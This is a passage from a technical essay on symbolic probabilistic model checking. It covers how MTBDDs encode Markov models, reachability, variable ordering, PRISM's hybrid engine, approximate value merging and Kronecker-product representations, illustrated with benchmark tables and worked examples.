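  x = 2              ->  0.5: x' = 0  +  0.5: x' = 2
```

Module 2 is the same with x and y exchanged. The main structural difference from the lock is the third command, which lets a blocked module take a step that changes nothing. The translation has four steps:

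1. Each variable gets two row bits and two column bits, for example x₁, x₂, x₁′ and x₂′.
2. For each command, Apply multiplies several small diagrams. One has the value 1 wherever the guard holds. Another gives the probability of each new value of the module's own variable. The rest are identities, one for every other module, because the other modules don't move.
3. Adding the results for all the commands of a module gives that module's matrix, P₁ or P₂. No two guards in a module hold at once, so the commands never compete for the same row.
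4. Each module gets a scheduler variable, s₁ or s₂, and the complete matrix is s₁ · P₁ + s₂ · P₂. Setting s₁ to 1 and s₂ to 0 selects a move by module 1.

Take the second command of module 2, which moves y from 1 to 2 if x ≤ 1. As a matrix it is

```
1 0 0       0 0 0
0 1 0   ⊗   0 0 1
0 0 0       0 0 0
```

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the left matrix by that entry times a copy of the right one. The left matrix is an identity in which the guard has erased the row x = 2. The result has nine rows and nine columns but only two non-zero entries, from (0, 1) to (0, 2) and from (1, 1) to (1, 2). MTBDDs need no special operation for the Kronecker product. The two matrices use different variables, so multiplying their diagrams with Apply gives the right answer.

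The variables follow the order of the model's text, which keeps the variables for each module together: s₁, x₁, x₁′, x₂, x₂′, s₂, y₁, y₁′, y₂, y₂′.

With random scheduling, the scheduler variables disappear and the matrix of the example is (P₁ + P₂)/2.

### Finding the reachable states

The matrix covers all potential states, including the one in which both modules are in state 2. To find the reachable states, the checker replaces every non-zero probability by 1, which gives a BDD T of the possible transitions. It starts with a set R that contains only the initial state and repeats three operations:

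- It intersects R with T, which gives all transitions that leave a state in R.
- It removes the row bits, which leaves the states that these transitions enter. To remove a bit, it joins the diagram for the value 0 and the diagram for the value 1 with "or".
- It renames the column bits as row bits and adds the new states to R.

The search ends when R stops changing, which means it is a fixed point of these operations. In the lock with two processes, R grows from 1 state to 3, then 6, then 8, and the fourth round adds nothing. With 20 processes, the last new states appear in round 21 and have one critical process and 19 waiting ones. Round 22 adds nothing, so R is complete. The checker then multiplies the matrix by the diagram of R to delete the rows of states outside R.

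Each round handles the whole set at once, but the intermediate sets can need larger diagrams than the final one. After k rounds, R contains the states at most k steps from the start. A waiting process accounts for one step and a critical process for two, so the diagram has to keep a running total of steps. With 20 processes, the diagram has several hundred nodes after ten rounds, compared with 59 at the end.

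Checking qualitative properties requires only operations of this kind. The graph searches that find the states where a property holds with probability 0 or 1 work on whole sets of states and follow transitions backwards, so they too can run entirely on BDDs.

### Adding the property automaton

A property automaton is encoded with a few more variables. The three-state automaton for "process 1 gets the lock before process 2" needs two row bits and two column bits. A small diagram describes its transitions. From "neither yet", the automaton moves to "process 1 first" if c₁′ is 1, moves to "process 2 first" if c₂′ is 1, and otherwise stays where it is. Multiplying this diagram by the matrix gives the product of model and automaton. *Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* (Klein, Baier and colleagues, 2016) describes how PRISM sets aside spare variables for this step before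 it builds the model. In PRISM's standard order, they come before all the modules' variables.

The position of these variables can greatly affect the size of the diagram. For example, tracking whether every process has held the lock at least once takes one automaton bit hᵢ per process. The reachable pairs of system state and automaton state are those in which at most one process is critical and a critical process has its bit set. If each hᵢ comes directly after the bits of process i, a BDD for this set needs 4n − 1 decision nodes, or 79 for 20 processes. If all the hᵢ come first, the diagram has to keep every combination of them separate until it tests which process is critical, and for 20 processes the hᵢ alone take 2²⁰ − 1 decision nodes, more than a million.

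### Thirty dining philosophers

De Alfaro and colleagues tested their tool on a randomised version of the dining philosophers, a standard problem in which neighbours around a table compete for shared forks. Each philosopher has 11 local states, so 30 of them have 11³⁰ potential states, about 1.75 · 10³¹. The property was a liveness property, which requires that something desirable eventually happens, under fair schedulers. The computer had 380 megabytes of memory. With nondeterministic scheduling, the results were:

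| Philosophers | Reachable states | Nodes, all potential states | Nodes, reachable states only | Construction (s) | Reachability (s) | Qualitative check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 770 | 451 | 779 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 64,858 | 887 | 2,178 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 4.21 · 10⁹ | 1,977 | 6,379 | 0.24 | 27.03 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 1.77 · 10¹⁹ | 4,157 | 14,429 | 1.45 | 389.56 | 0.49 |
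| 30 | 7.44 · 10²⁸ | 6,337 | 22,479 | 4.10 | 5,395 | 11.40 |

The decision diagram for the matrix over all potential states grows by exactly 218 nodes per philosopher. Removing the unreachable states raises this growth to 805 nodes per philosopher, from 10 philosophers onwards. Each additional philosopher multiplies the number of reachable states by about nine.

This result depends on how the states are encoded as bits. De Alfaro and colleagues also tried numbering the reachable states in the order a breadth-first search finds them and using the binary digits of each number as the bits. For five philosophers, that diagram has 354,902 nodes instead of 2,178, about 163 times as many. The numbers have little to do with what each philosopher is doing, so similar behaviour no longer produces identical parts that the diagram could share.

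The times are less impressive than the sizes. According to the abstract, construction and reachability-based checking take "a matter of seconds" for certain systems with up to 10³⁰ states. For 30 philosophers, construction and the qualitative check did take seconds, but finding the reachable states took an hour and a half. That was 14 times as long as for 20 philosophers, although the final diagram grew by only about half and the number of rounds rose from 120 to 180. Large intermediate sets, as in the lock, are a plausible cause.

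Random scheduling makes the diagrams grow much faster. The matrix has 26,269 nodes with 10 philosophers, 291,760 with 20 and 798,145 with 25, probably because the modules' matrices now overlap. In the two-module example, the probability of staying in the same state is the average of the modules' probabilities of doing so: 1/2 in state (0, 0), 1/4 in (0, 1) and 3/4 in (1, 2). More modules produce more possible averages, and the diagram has to track a running sum across all the modules. In the MDP, the scheduler variables prevent this by keeping each module's entries separate.

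### The whole matrix, compressed

Researchers originally used Kronecker products to avoid building the product's matrix, storing only the components' small matrices and the formula that connects them. De Alfaro and colleagues instead evaluate a similar formula to "construct the whole matrix" as a decision diagram. Every transition of the product has a path in the finished diagram, and a program can look up any probability with at most one test per variable.

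Hermanns and colleagues study a polling system in which a server visits 20 stations in turn and serves those that have a job. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, so its matrix contains rates instead of probabilities. The chain has 31 million reachable states and 341 million transitions. A sparse matrix would take about 4 gigabytes, whereas the MTBDD has 3,346 nodes and takes 65 kilobytes.

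Hermanns and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why such diagrams stay small. When two components run in parallel, their numbers of states multiply, but the number of nodes is at most a constant factor times the combined size of four diagrams: for each component, one diagram for its moves and one identity diagram, which records that it stays where it is. If component 1 has moved independently along a path, the rest of the path needs only the identity for component 2, and if component 1 has stayed, the diagram for component 2's moves follows. The factor depends on the number of actions, nondeterministic choices and distinct probabilities. It is usually small in practice, but Hermanns and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct models in which it is large.

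Decision diagrams don't list the product's states, but they do build its complete transition relation in compressed form. Computing a numerical answer also requires the value vector, which often compresses far less well than the transition matrix.

### When the diagram itself explodes

Most sets of states have no small diagram under any variable order. There are 2^(2⁴⁰) sets of 40-bit states, so identifying one takes about 2⁴⁰ bits on average. A BDD node stores the name of a variable and two arrows in fewer than a hundred bits, so a typical set needs more than ten billion nodes. Decision diagrams work on engineers' models because those models are far more regular than a typical set.

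Even a regular model needs a suitable order. In the polling system, Hermanns and colleagues compared two orders that differ only in whether the server's variables come first or last:

| Diagram for 20 stations | Server first | Server last |
|---|---|---|
| All potential states | 3,704 nodes | 4,632 nodes |
| Reachable states only | 13,135 nodes | 9,507,435 nodes |

The server can be serving a station only if that station has a job. If the server's position comes first in the ordering, the diagram needs to check this for only one station. If it comes last, the diagram must distinguish all 2²⁰ combinations of stations with and without jobs until it reaches that position. Hermanns and colleagues recommend placing components that interact close together, and placing a component that interacts with many others near the top.

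Choosing a good variable order cannot help if the coupling between components is irregular. The lock's guard leaves only two cases to distinguish at each level. If entry depended on how many processes are waiting, there would be up to n + 1 cases, and the diagram would still be manageable. If entry depended on exactly which processes are waiting, according to an arbitrary list of permitted combinations, there could be exponentially many cases.

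Removing states can also make a diagram larger. The diagram of the matrix for 30 philosophers more than triples in size without the unreachable states, because deleting them breaks up regular patterns. Hermanns, Meyer-Kayser and Siegle, in *Multi Terminal Binary Decision Diagrams to Represent and Analyse Continuous Time Markov Chains*, give a small example with four machines, two each of two types, that fail and are repaired. The full model has 16 states and a diagram of 39 nodes. Treating machines of the same type as interchangeable reduces the model to 9 states but increases the diagram to 59 nodes. One reason is that two working machines of the same type fail at twice the rate of one, so the smaller model contains eight different rates instead of four.

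Large counters, however, can take little memory. In the same work, a queue with room for 2ᵏ − 1 jobs needs only 7k − 1 nodes, because arrivals and departures change the counter in the same way at almost every value. With two such queues in a row, a megabyte would be enough to store a model with 10¹⁷⁵³ states.

### What reordering can do

Finding the best variable order is NP-complete, so tools rely on heuristics. The most common is sifting, which moves one variable at a time through all positions and leaves it where the diagram is smallest. Group sifting does the same with blocks of variables that must stay together.

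Klein and colleagues added group sifting to PRISM, whose code relied on a fixed variable order. Their program builds the model, finds a better order, rearranges the modules and variables in the model's text to match, and builds the model again. They tested it on 208 instances from PRISM's benchmark collection. In the most striking case, the model "mapk-cascade", the number of nodes fell from 1,478,511 to 96,718 and the build time from 174 seconds to 2.

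Keeping the bits of each variable together can prevent reordering from shrinking the diagram. For a pair of connected queues with a capacity of 4,095, ordinary group sifting gave no reduction. When Klein and colleagues allowed it to move single bits, the diagram shrank by 36 percent, and when they also allowed bits to cross from one module to another, it shrank by 64 percent. In a model of a computer cluster, however, either freedom alone shrank the diagram by about half, while both together shrank it by only 8 percent.

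A smaller diagram doesn't speed up the analysis by the same proportion. For a model of a server with 442 million states, reordering the variables cut the matrix's diagram from 140,556 nodes to 37,674, but the time for a numerical query fell by only 23 percent, from 3,665 seconds to 2,833.

The main weakness of this approach is that sifting begins only when the first diagram is complete. If a model doesn't fit in memory in its original order, this kind of reordering cannot start. One instance of a network protocol exceeded the one-hour limit because building it in the original order took 45 minutes and sifting could not finish in the remaining time. Several instances of a model named "crowds" took much longer to build after reordering, because the new order suited the final matrix but not the intermediate diagrams. Klein and colleagues suggest adjusting the order continuously during construction,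 which would require substantial changes to PRISM.

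## Why computing probabilities brings the state space back

Once a checker has the transition matrix as a decision diagram, the amount of work left depends on the property. To check whether a probability is 0 or 1, it only needs more searches on BDDs. For any other probability, it has to compute the value vector, and a diagram of that vector can have more nodes than the product has states.

### Finding the states with probability 1

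The search for the states with maximum probability 1 works with two sets. Y contains the states that are still candidates, and at first that is every state. X grows from the target set T:

1. Set X to T.
2. Add every state that has an action whose possible successors all lie in Y, with at least one of them in X. Repeat until X stops growing.
3. If X equals Y, stop. Otherwise replace Y by X and return to step 1.

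The four-state task from the first section, with the success state s2 as its target, shows why one pass isn't enough. In the first pass, X gains s1, which has a chance of success, and then s0, which leads to s1. Only the failure state s3 drops out. In the second pass, both actions of s1 can lead to s3, which is no longer in Y, so s1 drops out, and s0 drops out as a result. A third pass changes nothing. Success has probability 1 only from s2, which is consistent with the 0.75 that value iteration approached from s0. If the safe action could only succeed or return to s0, then s0, s1 and s2 would all remain in Y.

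The result is correct because every non-target state left in Y has an action that keeps the system inside Y and may move it one step closer to T. From any state in Y, a scheduler that always picks such actions reaches T within |Y| steps with probability at least c, for some fixed c > 0. The probability that it has not reached T after m|Y| steps is therefore at most (1 − c)ᵐ, which tends to 0 as m grows.

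Each step translates into BDD operations. The checker intersects the diagram of possible transitions with the complement of Y and removes the column bits, which gives the pairs of state and action that can leave Y. The same operation with X gives the pairs that can enter X. The checker then subtracts the first set of pairs from the second and removes the action bits to get the states to add. None of these operations uses probabilities, so every diagram has only two end nodes.

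To find the states where the minimum probability of reaching T is 1, the checker first finds the states from which some scheduler can avoid T forever. It starts with all non-target states and repeatedly deletes those where every action can lead outside the current set. The minimum probability is 1 exactly for the states that cannot reach any of the remaining states without passing through T. In the lock, with "process 1 is critical" as the target, all six other states remain, because a scheduler can always run process 2 instead.

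These searches are useful even when the user wants a number. If a system tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, value iteration gives the probability of success as 1 − 2⁻ᵏ after k rounds and never reaches 1, whereas the graph search gives exactly 1. The search also leaves fewer unknowns for the numerical phase. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker report in *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM* that BDDs handle the graph searches efficiently, while numerical computation with MTBDDs is unpredictable. The property checked for the 30 dining philosophers in the previous section was qualitative, so it needed only the graph searches.

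### One end node for every value

An MTBDD needs a separate end node for every distinct number in the vector, so it can stay small only if the states have few different probabilities.

Take n components that can fail and never recover. In each step, every working component i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The question is how likely it is that all of them have failed within k steps. One component fails in that time with probability qᵢ = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The value of a state is the product of the qᵢ of the components that still work. For three components and k = 2, the values are:

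| Still working | All rates 0.2 | Rates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.1296 | 0.0684 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1296 | 0.0969 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1296 | 0.1836 |
| all | 0.0467 | 0.0349 |

With equal rates, each entry of the vector depends only on the number of working components, so there are n + 1 distinct values. The diagram needs a separate node for the i-th component for each possible number of working components among the first i − 1. That is i nodes for the i-th component and n(n + 1)/2 decision nodes overall. For n = 20, the diagram has 210 decision nodes and 21 end nodes, 231 in total, while the vector has 1,048,576 entries.

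With different rates, the products generally all differ, so there are 2ⁿ values. For n = 20, the diagram is a complete binary tree with 2,097,151 nodes. At the 20 bytes per node that Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker give for PRISM, it takes 42 megabytes, compared with 8 megabytes for a plain array of the same numbers. The diagram is this large even though twenty factors determine the whole function, which can be written on one line.

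In this model the matrix has the same problem, because each of its entries multiplies one probability for every working component. A small change to the model shows that a compact matrix does not guarantee a compact answer. In the changed model the components take turns, so that only component 1 can fail in the first step, only component 2 in the second, and so on. Every non-zero entry of the matrix is now pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ or 1, and its diagram for 20 components has roughly 2,000 nodes. But with k full rounds still to go, the values at the start of a round are the same million products as before.

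### What iteration does to a diagram

Value iteration repeatedly multiplies the matrix by the current vector. An MTBDD implementation can do this recursively, by splitting the matrix into four blocks and the vector into two halves. If the blocks are A, B, C and D and the halves are x and y, the upper half of the result is Ax + By and the lower half is Cx + Dy. The program keeps splitting until it reaches single numbers, and caches each partial result. The cache helps only when the same block is multiplied by the same part of the vector again, so a vector without repetition is slow to multiply as well as large to store.

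The starting vector contains only zeros and ones, but each step can add new values. Two states that start with the same value get different values as soon as their successors' values differ, and they rarely become equal again. In the turn-taking model, the states in which component 1 is next have 2ᵐ different non-zero values with m steps to go, so the number doubles with every step until it reaches 2²⁰ after one round.

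Small models have the same problem. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) gives the example of a Markov chain with seven states. After five iterations the vector contains seven distinct values, so the MTBDD does not compress it. In an earlier conference version of their paper, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2002) observed the same in large continuous-time models, where the vector soon has almost as many distinct values as there are states.

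One exception is the coin protocol in Aspnes and Herlihy's randomised consensus algorithm. With ten processes it has 5.2 billion states, yet PRISM's purely symbolic engine takes only 8.4 seconds per iteration on a 450 MHz machine. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker attribute this to the structure in both the model and the vectors, and to the small number of different probabilities in the model, which they consider typical of randomised distributed algorithms.

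Could a different solver avoid the repeated multiplication? Gaussian elimination solves linear equations exactly by removing one unknown at a time, and the Simplex method does something similar for the linear programs that belong to MDPs. Both are worse for decision diagrams, because they change the matrix. To eliminate a state s from a Markov chain, the solver replaces every path u → s → t by a direct transition with probability

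P(u, s) · P(s, t) / (1 − P(s, s))

Eliminating a state s changes only the rows of its predecessors. Suppose the diagram stored component 3's moves once, for all combinations of the other components' states. After the elimination, the moves differ in a few of those combinations, and the diagram has to store them separately. Every further elimination breaks up more of the pattern. The solver also has to eliminate the states one by one, so it ends up listing them. Iteration only reads the matrix, so the matrix's diagram stays intact.

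### A diagram for the matrix, an array for the values

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker concluded that the matrix and the vector need different data structures. PRISM's hybrid engine stores the matrix as an MTBDD and the vector as an ordinary array, whose size doesn't depend on how many different numbers it contains.

Connecting the diagram to the array is difficult because the diagram identifies a state by its bits, while the array identifies it by its position. Reading the bits as a binary number would give each state a position, but it would also reserve room for every unreachable combination. For the lock with 20 processes, an array with 2⁴⁰ positions would take 8.8 terabytes, although the 11.5 million reachable states need only 92 megabytes.

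The hybrid engine therefore numbers only the reachable states. It stores an offset at each node of the diagram, which is the number of reachable states that agree with the path so far and have a 0 at this bit. When a path takes the 1-branch, the program adds the offset to a running total, because the path has skipped that many states. In the lock with two processes, six of the eight reachable states have c₁ = 0, so the offset for c₁ is 6. If process 1 is critical, a further offset of 1 separates "process 2 idle" from "process 2 waiting", so CI gets the number 6 and CW gets 6 + 1 = 7. The numbering starts from 0 and follows the order of the table in the first section.

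A multiplication is now one walk through the diagram:

- It begins at the top with a row total and a column total of 0, and with a new array full of zeros.
- At a node for a row bit, it first follows the 0-branch with both totals unchanged, then the 1-branch with the offset added to the row total. Nodes for column bits change the column total in the same way.
- At a non-zero end node with value p, it multiplies p by the old array's entry at the column total and adds the result to the new array's entry at the row total.

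If a fair coin decides which process of the lock moves, the transition from CI to CW has probability 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1. The walk reaches this matrix entry with row total 6 and column total 7, so it adds 0.1 times entry 7 of the old vector to entry 6 of the new one. The walk visits the matrix entries in a strange order, but this doesn't affect the result because it only adds. An MDP takes several such multiplications per round instead of one.

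The offsets reduce compression somewhat. A path that skips a bit would also skip its offset, so the program has to put back most of the nodes that the reduction rules removed. It also has to duplicate some shared nodes. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker illustrate this with a four-state model in which state 2 is unreachable. The same block of numbers occurs twice in its matrix, once in the rows of states 0 and 1 and once in the rows of states 2 and 3. Within the block, the lower row has one reachable state before it in the first occurrence and none in the second. One node cannot store both offsets, so the program makes two copies.

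The walk visits a shared node once for every place where its block occurs in the matrix, so the time grows with the number of transitions rather than the number of nodes. To shorten the walk, the engine replaces each node at one level of the diagram with a small explicit matrix of its block. It uses the highest level at which these matrices fit into 1,024 kilobytes.

### What the hybrid method gains

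Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker compared the engines on a workstation with one gigabyte of memory. The models were a Kanban manufacturing system, Herman's self-stabilising algorithm and the coin protocol. These are the average times per iteration in seconds, with a dash where they report none:

| Model | Reachable states | MTBDD only | Sparse matrix | Hybrid | Hybrid with explicit blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
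| Kanban, 3 jobs | 58,400 | 45.5 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Kanban, 5 jobs | 2,546,432 | – | 2.85 | 24.41 | 3.09 |
| Kanban, 7 jobs | 41,644,800 | – | – | 437 | 61.9 |
| Herman, 15 processes | 32,768 | 13.2 | 1.40 | 2.22 | 0.80 |
| Herman, 19 processes | 524,288 | 803 | – | 187 | 66.2 |
| Coin, 6 processes | 2,376,448 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 5.58 | 3.02 |
| Coin, 8 processes | 114,757,632 | 3.17 | – | – | – |

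On the smallest Kanban model, storing the vector in an array makes an iteration about 140 times faster than with MTBDDs alone, and adding explicit blocks makes it over a thousand times faster. With these blocks, the hybrid engine is nearly as fast as the sparse matrix on the Kanban system and faster on Herman's algorithm, but on the coin protocol it is slower than both the sparse matrix and MTBDDs alone.

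The hybrid engine is limited by the memory its vectors need. For the Kanban system with 7 jobs, a sparse matrix would take 5.4 gigabytes, while the hybrid engine's matrix takes one megabyte. But the iterative method needs two vectors, an old one and a new one, and each holds 41.6 million 8-byte numbers and takes 333 megabytes. Together they use over 600 times as much memory as the hybrid engine's matrix. For the coin protocol with 8 processes, one vector would take 918 megabytes, which leaves no room for a second.

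Miner and Parker put the typical gain at about one order of magnitude in the number of states. A larger gain is hard to get because the vectors still need memory for every state. In the Kanban model, which has about 11 transitions per state, a sparse matrix needs around 134 bytes per state and two vectors need 16. Shrinking the matrix to almost nothing reduces the total from 150 bytes to 16, a factor of nine. Each new process slightly more than doubles the number of states in the lock model, so a tenfold gain allows three more processes.

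The method also restricts the choice of solver. Gauss-Seidel iteration usually converges in fewer rounds and needs only one vector, because it uses each new value immediately. But this requires reading the matrix row by row, which isn't possible in a single traversal of the diagram. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker mention a partial remedy, a variant that works on blocks of rows.

Ten years later the division of labour was still the same. In *Towards faster numerical solution of Continuous Time Markov Chains*, Schuster (2012) regards building and storing the state graph as a solved problem and the quantitative analysis as an open one. His solver keeps the graph in a modified MTBDD and the vectors in ordinary arrays. Other researchers have stored the vector on disk or across several computers, which makes room for a larger vector but does not reduce the number of entries it needs.

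### Merging values that are almost equal

One way to reduce the number of distinct values is to treat nearly equal values as the same. Hachtel and colleagues did this in the 1990s when they computed long-run probabilities for digital circuits with up to 10²⁷ states. According to Miner and Parker, Hachtel's group had to round every value below some threshold to zero to handle the vectors.

Planning researchers, who solve MDPs with the same diagrams, developed more careful versions. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey put online in 2011, describes a problem whose exact value function needs a tree with 40,000 leaves but a decision diagram with fewer than 2,200 internal nodes. Sharing was enough in that case, but for harder problems, St-Aubin, Hoey and Boutilier (2000), in *APRICODD*, replace the numbers at the end nodes with ranges during value iteration, so that end nodes with similar values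 can merge. They demonstrate the method on MDPs with up to 34 billion states. The survey warns, based on similar work with trees, that more aggressive pruning reduces computing time very rapidly but tends to increase the error just as fast.

*Bounded Approximate Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Hybrid MDPs* (2013) presents an algorithm that tracks the error as it merges nodes. It takes two end nodes, looks for a replacement that fits both, and measures how far the replacement is from either. It adds this distance to the larger of the errors the two nodes already carry, and merges them only if the sum is below a limit ε.

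In verification, errors can also add up over successive rounds. Taking averages and maxima never enlarges an error, so if each round adds at most δ, the total after k rounds is at most kδ. With δ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is a harmless 0.00006 or so for a property with 59 rounds, but about 0.07 for the consensus model from the first section, which needs 70,681. Reachability probabilities are not discounted, so the bound keeps growing with k. Planners often discount future rewards, which makes old errors fade, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the total never exceeds 10δ.

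Ordinary decision-diagram software already merges values in this way. *Numerical Errors in Quantitative System Analysis With Decision Diagrams* (2025) describes the usual rule, which is that if a new value lies within δ of an existing end node, the program uses that node and discards the new value. This can stop value iteration early. Once every value changes by less than δ per round, the program may keep returning the old end nodes, so the vector appears to have converged.

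This merging rule introduces additive errors, while floating-point rounding introduces errors proportional to the value. *Numerical Errors in Quantitative System Analysis With Decision Diagrams* finds that the additive errors do far more damage. But a proportional merging rule would never merge a small value with 0, and such mergers can save a lot of space.

Suppose a program multiplies the failing components' factors one after another and rounds the running product to three decimals each time. At most 1,001 different products can then occur at any level, so the diagram for 20 components has at most about 12,000 nodes instead of two million. Each rounding adds an error of at most 0.0005, so the total error is at most 0.01. This is too large for computing the value of the initial state, in which all 20 components work. With factors around 0.36, that value is about 10⁻⁹, and the approximate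 diagram can only show that it is below roughly 0.01. Engineers who verify safety-critical systems often want to know such small values.

### Probabilities along the path

The failure example has a million values but only twenty factors, which suggests storing the factors inside the diagram and multiplying them along each path. Bozga and Maler's probabilistic decision graphs, which Miner and Parker describe, do this. The example needs about two nodes per component in such a graph, apart from a constant that scales the whole vector.

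The next round of value iteration adds such functions together. The sum of two products is generally not a product, so the graph can lose its compact form again. Buchholz and Kemper tried these graphs for continuous-time Markov chains and found that the extra work of manipulating them slowed the computation. Miner and Parker ask whether typical vectors contain any structure to exploit.

One can also avoid the vector altogether if the number of steps is fixed. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (2021) starts from a system much like the failing components: n factories in parallel, each with its own probabilities. Its tool, Rubicon, passes the model to probabilistic inference software. Such software represents every random choice along a run as a Boolean variable and builds an ordinary BDD for the event in question, instead of computing a value for every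 state.

With one variable per component and step, 20 components and 10 steps give 200 variables. The decision diagram for the event "every component fails at least once" needs one decision node per variable. A single pass from the bottom up computes the event's probability by weighting the results of each node's two branches with pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ. The diagram has two end nodes however much the failure rates differ, because the probabilities are attached to the variables.

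The drawbacks are that the number of variables grows with the number of steps and that the pass gives a result for only one initial state. The method is also limited to Markov chains with a deadline. An MDP would require maximizing over schedulers, whose choices may depend on everything that has happened so far.

### Expressions at the end nodes

*Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, June 2026) generalises both kinds of node. A decision node in its diagrams can test a formula such as A[0] > 0, and an end node can hold an expression such as x/2. One end node can therefore represent infinitely many values, which makes the diagrams suitable for programs with unbounded integers and arrays.

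The method works backwards through the text of a program, starting from the quantity whose expected value the user wants. At an assignment, it substitutes the new expression for the variable. At a coin flip, it forms the weighted sum of the diagrams for the two outcomes, and at a conditional, it joins two diagrams under a test. In one example, a loop goes through the N entries of an array, flips a fair coin for each positive entry, and sets x to 0 on heads. The expected final value of x is x/2ʲ, where j is the number of positive entries. Earlier tools list a separate case for each combination of positive and non-positive entries, 2ᴺ in all. The expected value depends only on the number of positive entries, so the diagram grows quadratically with N.

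This is the same triangle of counts as for components with equal failure rates, and the saving has the same cause. If each array entry had a coin with its own bias, the diagram would generally have 2ᴺ different expressions in its end nodes. Expressions help more with sums. If the program instead adds each entry to x with probability 1/2, the expected result is x + (A[0] + … + A[N−1])/2, which fits in one end node. An MTBDD would need an end node for every possible total.

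A path through the diagram can be impossible because its tests contradict one another, for example by requiring the same number to equal both 1 and 2. Basgöze and colleagues find and remove such paths with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of arithmetical or logical conditions has a solution. In a loop that counts heads and tails, this reduces the diagram for N = 40 from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. On a program that shifts array entries to the right, however, their tool fails to prune the diagram and performs worse than Caesar, the verifier they compare it with.

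For loops, the tool can unroll the program round by round, much as value iteration does, or check a bound that the user supplies. For example, suppose a loop flips a fair coin until it lands heads and counts the tails, and the user claims that the expected count is at most 1. Assuming this bound for the state after one flip isn't enough to prove it, because applying the bound even after heads gives 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (1 + 1) = 1.5. Looking one round further shows that the loop adds nothing after heads, so the calculation becomes 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · (1 + 1) = 1, which proves the claim. Such proofs don't need a value for each state, but they need a suitable bound, and some true bounds can't be proved this way however many rounds the tool unrolls.

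Basgöze and colleagues report scaling the verification of a distributed network protocol from 5 to 25 participants, and of array programs from 5 entries to hundreds. With enough threads, their tool also beats the MTBDD engine of the model checker Storm on two of three families of small grid-walk programs.

The figure of 25 participants is little evidence about concurrency, because the program in the appendix is a single sequential loop. The protocol is a version of Rabin's mutual exclusion algorithm, and a variable i holds the number of participants still in the running. Each of them flips a coin and may drop out, and the loop repeats until at most one is left. The participants have no local states, and no scheduler interleaves their steps. With 25 participants, i can take only 26 values, whereas 25 separate processes with two states each would have 2²⁵ combinations. The modeller could merge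 the participants into a single count because they are identical.

The number 25 is also hard to match with the printed program. The parameter that varies, b, appears only in the bound, which is 5/7 + 10⁻ᵇ for two or three participants and the trivial 1 for more. With three participants, the chance that exactly one is left at the end is 5/7, so a larger b requires a more precise proof about the same small group. None of the 18 programs in the appendix contains processes that run in parallel, and the programming language has no construct for them. How well these diagrams would work with twenty different components and a scheduler is an open question.

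## Keeping the components' transition relations separate

If the failing components of the previous section have different failure rates, the value vector and the transition matrix both contain too many distinct values for an MTBDD to represent compactly. A program can avoid this problem for the matrix by storing one small matrix per component and multiplying their entries only when it needs the result.

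Brigitte Plateau introduced this approach in the 1980s for stochastic automata networks. *Behaviour analysis of communication systems* (Siegle, 2002) describes these networks as continuous-time Markov chains that run in parallel and perform some events together.

### The product's matrix as a formula

Take two components that are either working (0) or failed (1). In each step, component 1 fails with probability 0.1 and component 2 with probability 0.2, and neither ever recovers:

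```
P₁ =  0.9  0.1        P₂ =  0.8  0.2
      0    1                0    1
```

The components are independent, so the pair goes from (i₁, i₂) to (j₁, j₂) with probability P₁(i₁, j₁) · P₂(i₂, j₂). The matrix with these entries is the Kronecker product P₁ ⊗ P₂:

```
        00     01     10     11
00     0.72   0.18   0.08   0.02
01     0      0.9    0      0.1
10     0      0      0.8    0.2
11     0      0      0      1
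```

For 20 such components, the small matrices contain 60 non-zero numbers, while the product's matrix has 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion.

If only one component moves at a time, the others contribute identity matrices. If a fair coin decides which of two components moves, the matrix is (P₁ ⊗ I + I ⊗ P₂)/2. In continuous time, the entries are rates, and independent components practically never move at the same instant, so the matrix is R₁ ⊗ I + I ⊗ R₂, the Kronecker sum of R₁ and R₂.

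Each shared event adds one more product to the formula. Buchholz, Ciardo and colleagues (1997), in *Complexity of Kronecker Operations on Sparse Matrices*, give an example with two components that each have local states 0 and 1. Component 1 can go from 0 to 1 alone at rate 3.6, and component 2 can go from 1 to 0 alone at rate 3.5. A shared event takes component 1 from 1 to 0 and component 2 from 0 to 1. Its basic rate is 4 and the components weight it by 0.4 and 0.5, so it happens at rate 4 · 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8. If W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of weights, the complete matrix R₁ ⊗ I + I ⊗ R₂ + 4 · W₁ ⊗ W₂ is

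```
       00    01    10    11
00     0     0     3.6   0
01     3.5   0     0     3.6
10     0     0.8   0     0
11     0     0     3.5   0
```

The same pattern works for any number of components, with an identity matrix for each component that takes no part in an event.

### Guards and rates that depend on other components

Components can also influence each other without moving together. De Alfaro and colleagues mention functional transitions, whose rate or probability depends on the state of another component. The lock's entry guard is a simple case, because "no other process is critical" is a separate condition on each of the other processes. With the local states in the order idle, waiting, critical, three matrices are enough:

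```
L =  0.8  0.2  0        E =  0  0  0        D =  1  0  0
     0    0    0             0  0  1             0  1  0
     0.5  0    0.5           0  0  0             0  0  0
```

L contains the steps that a process can take whatever the others do, and E contains its entry into the critical state. D leaves a process where it is, but only if that process isn't critical. When process 1 moves, the matrix of the MDP is

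L ⊗ I ⊗ … ⊗ I + E ⊗ D ⊗ … ⊗ D

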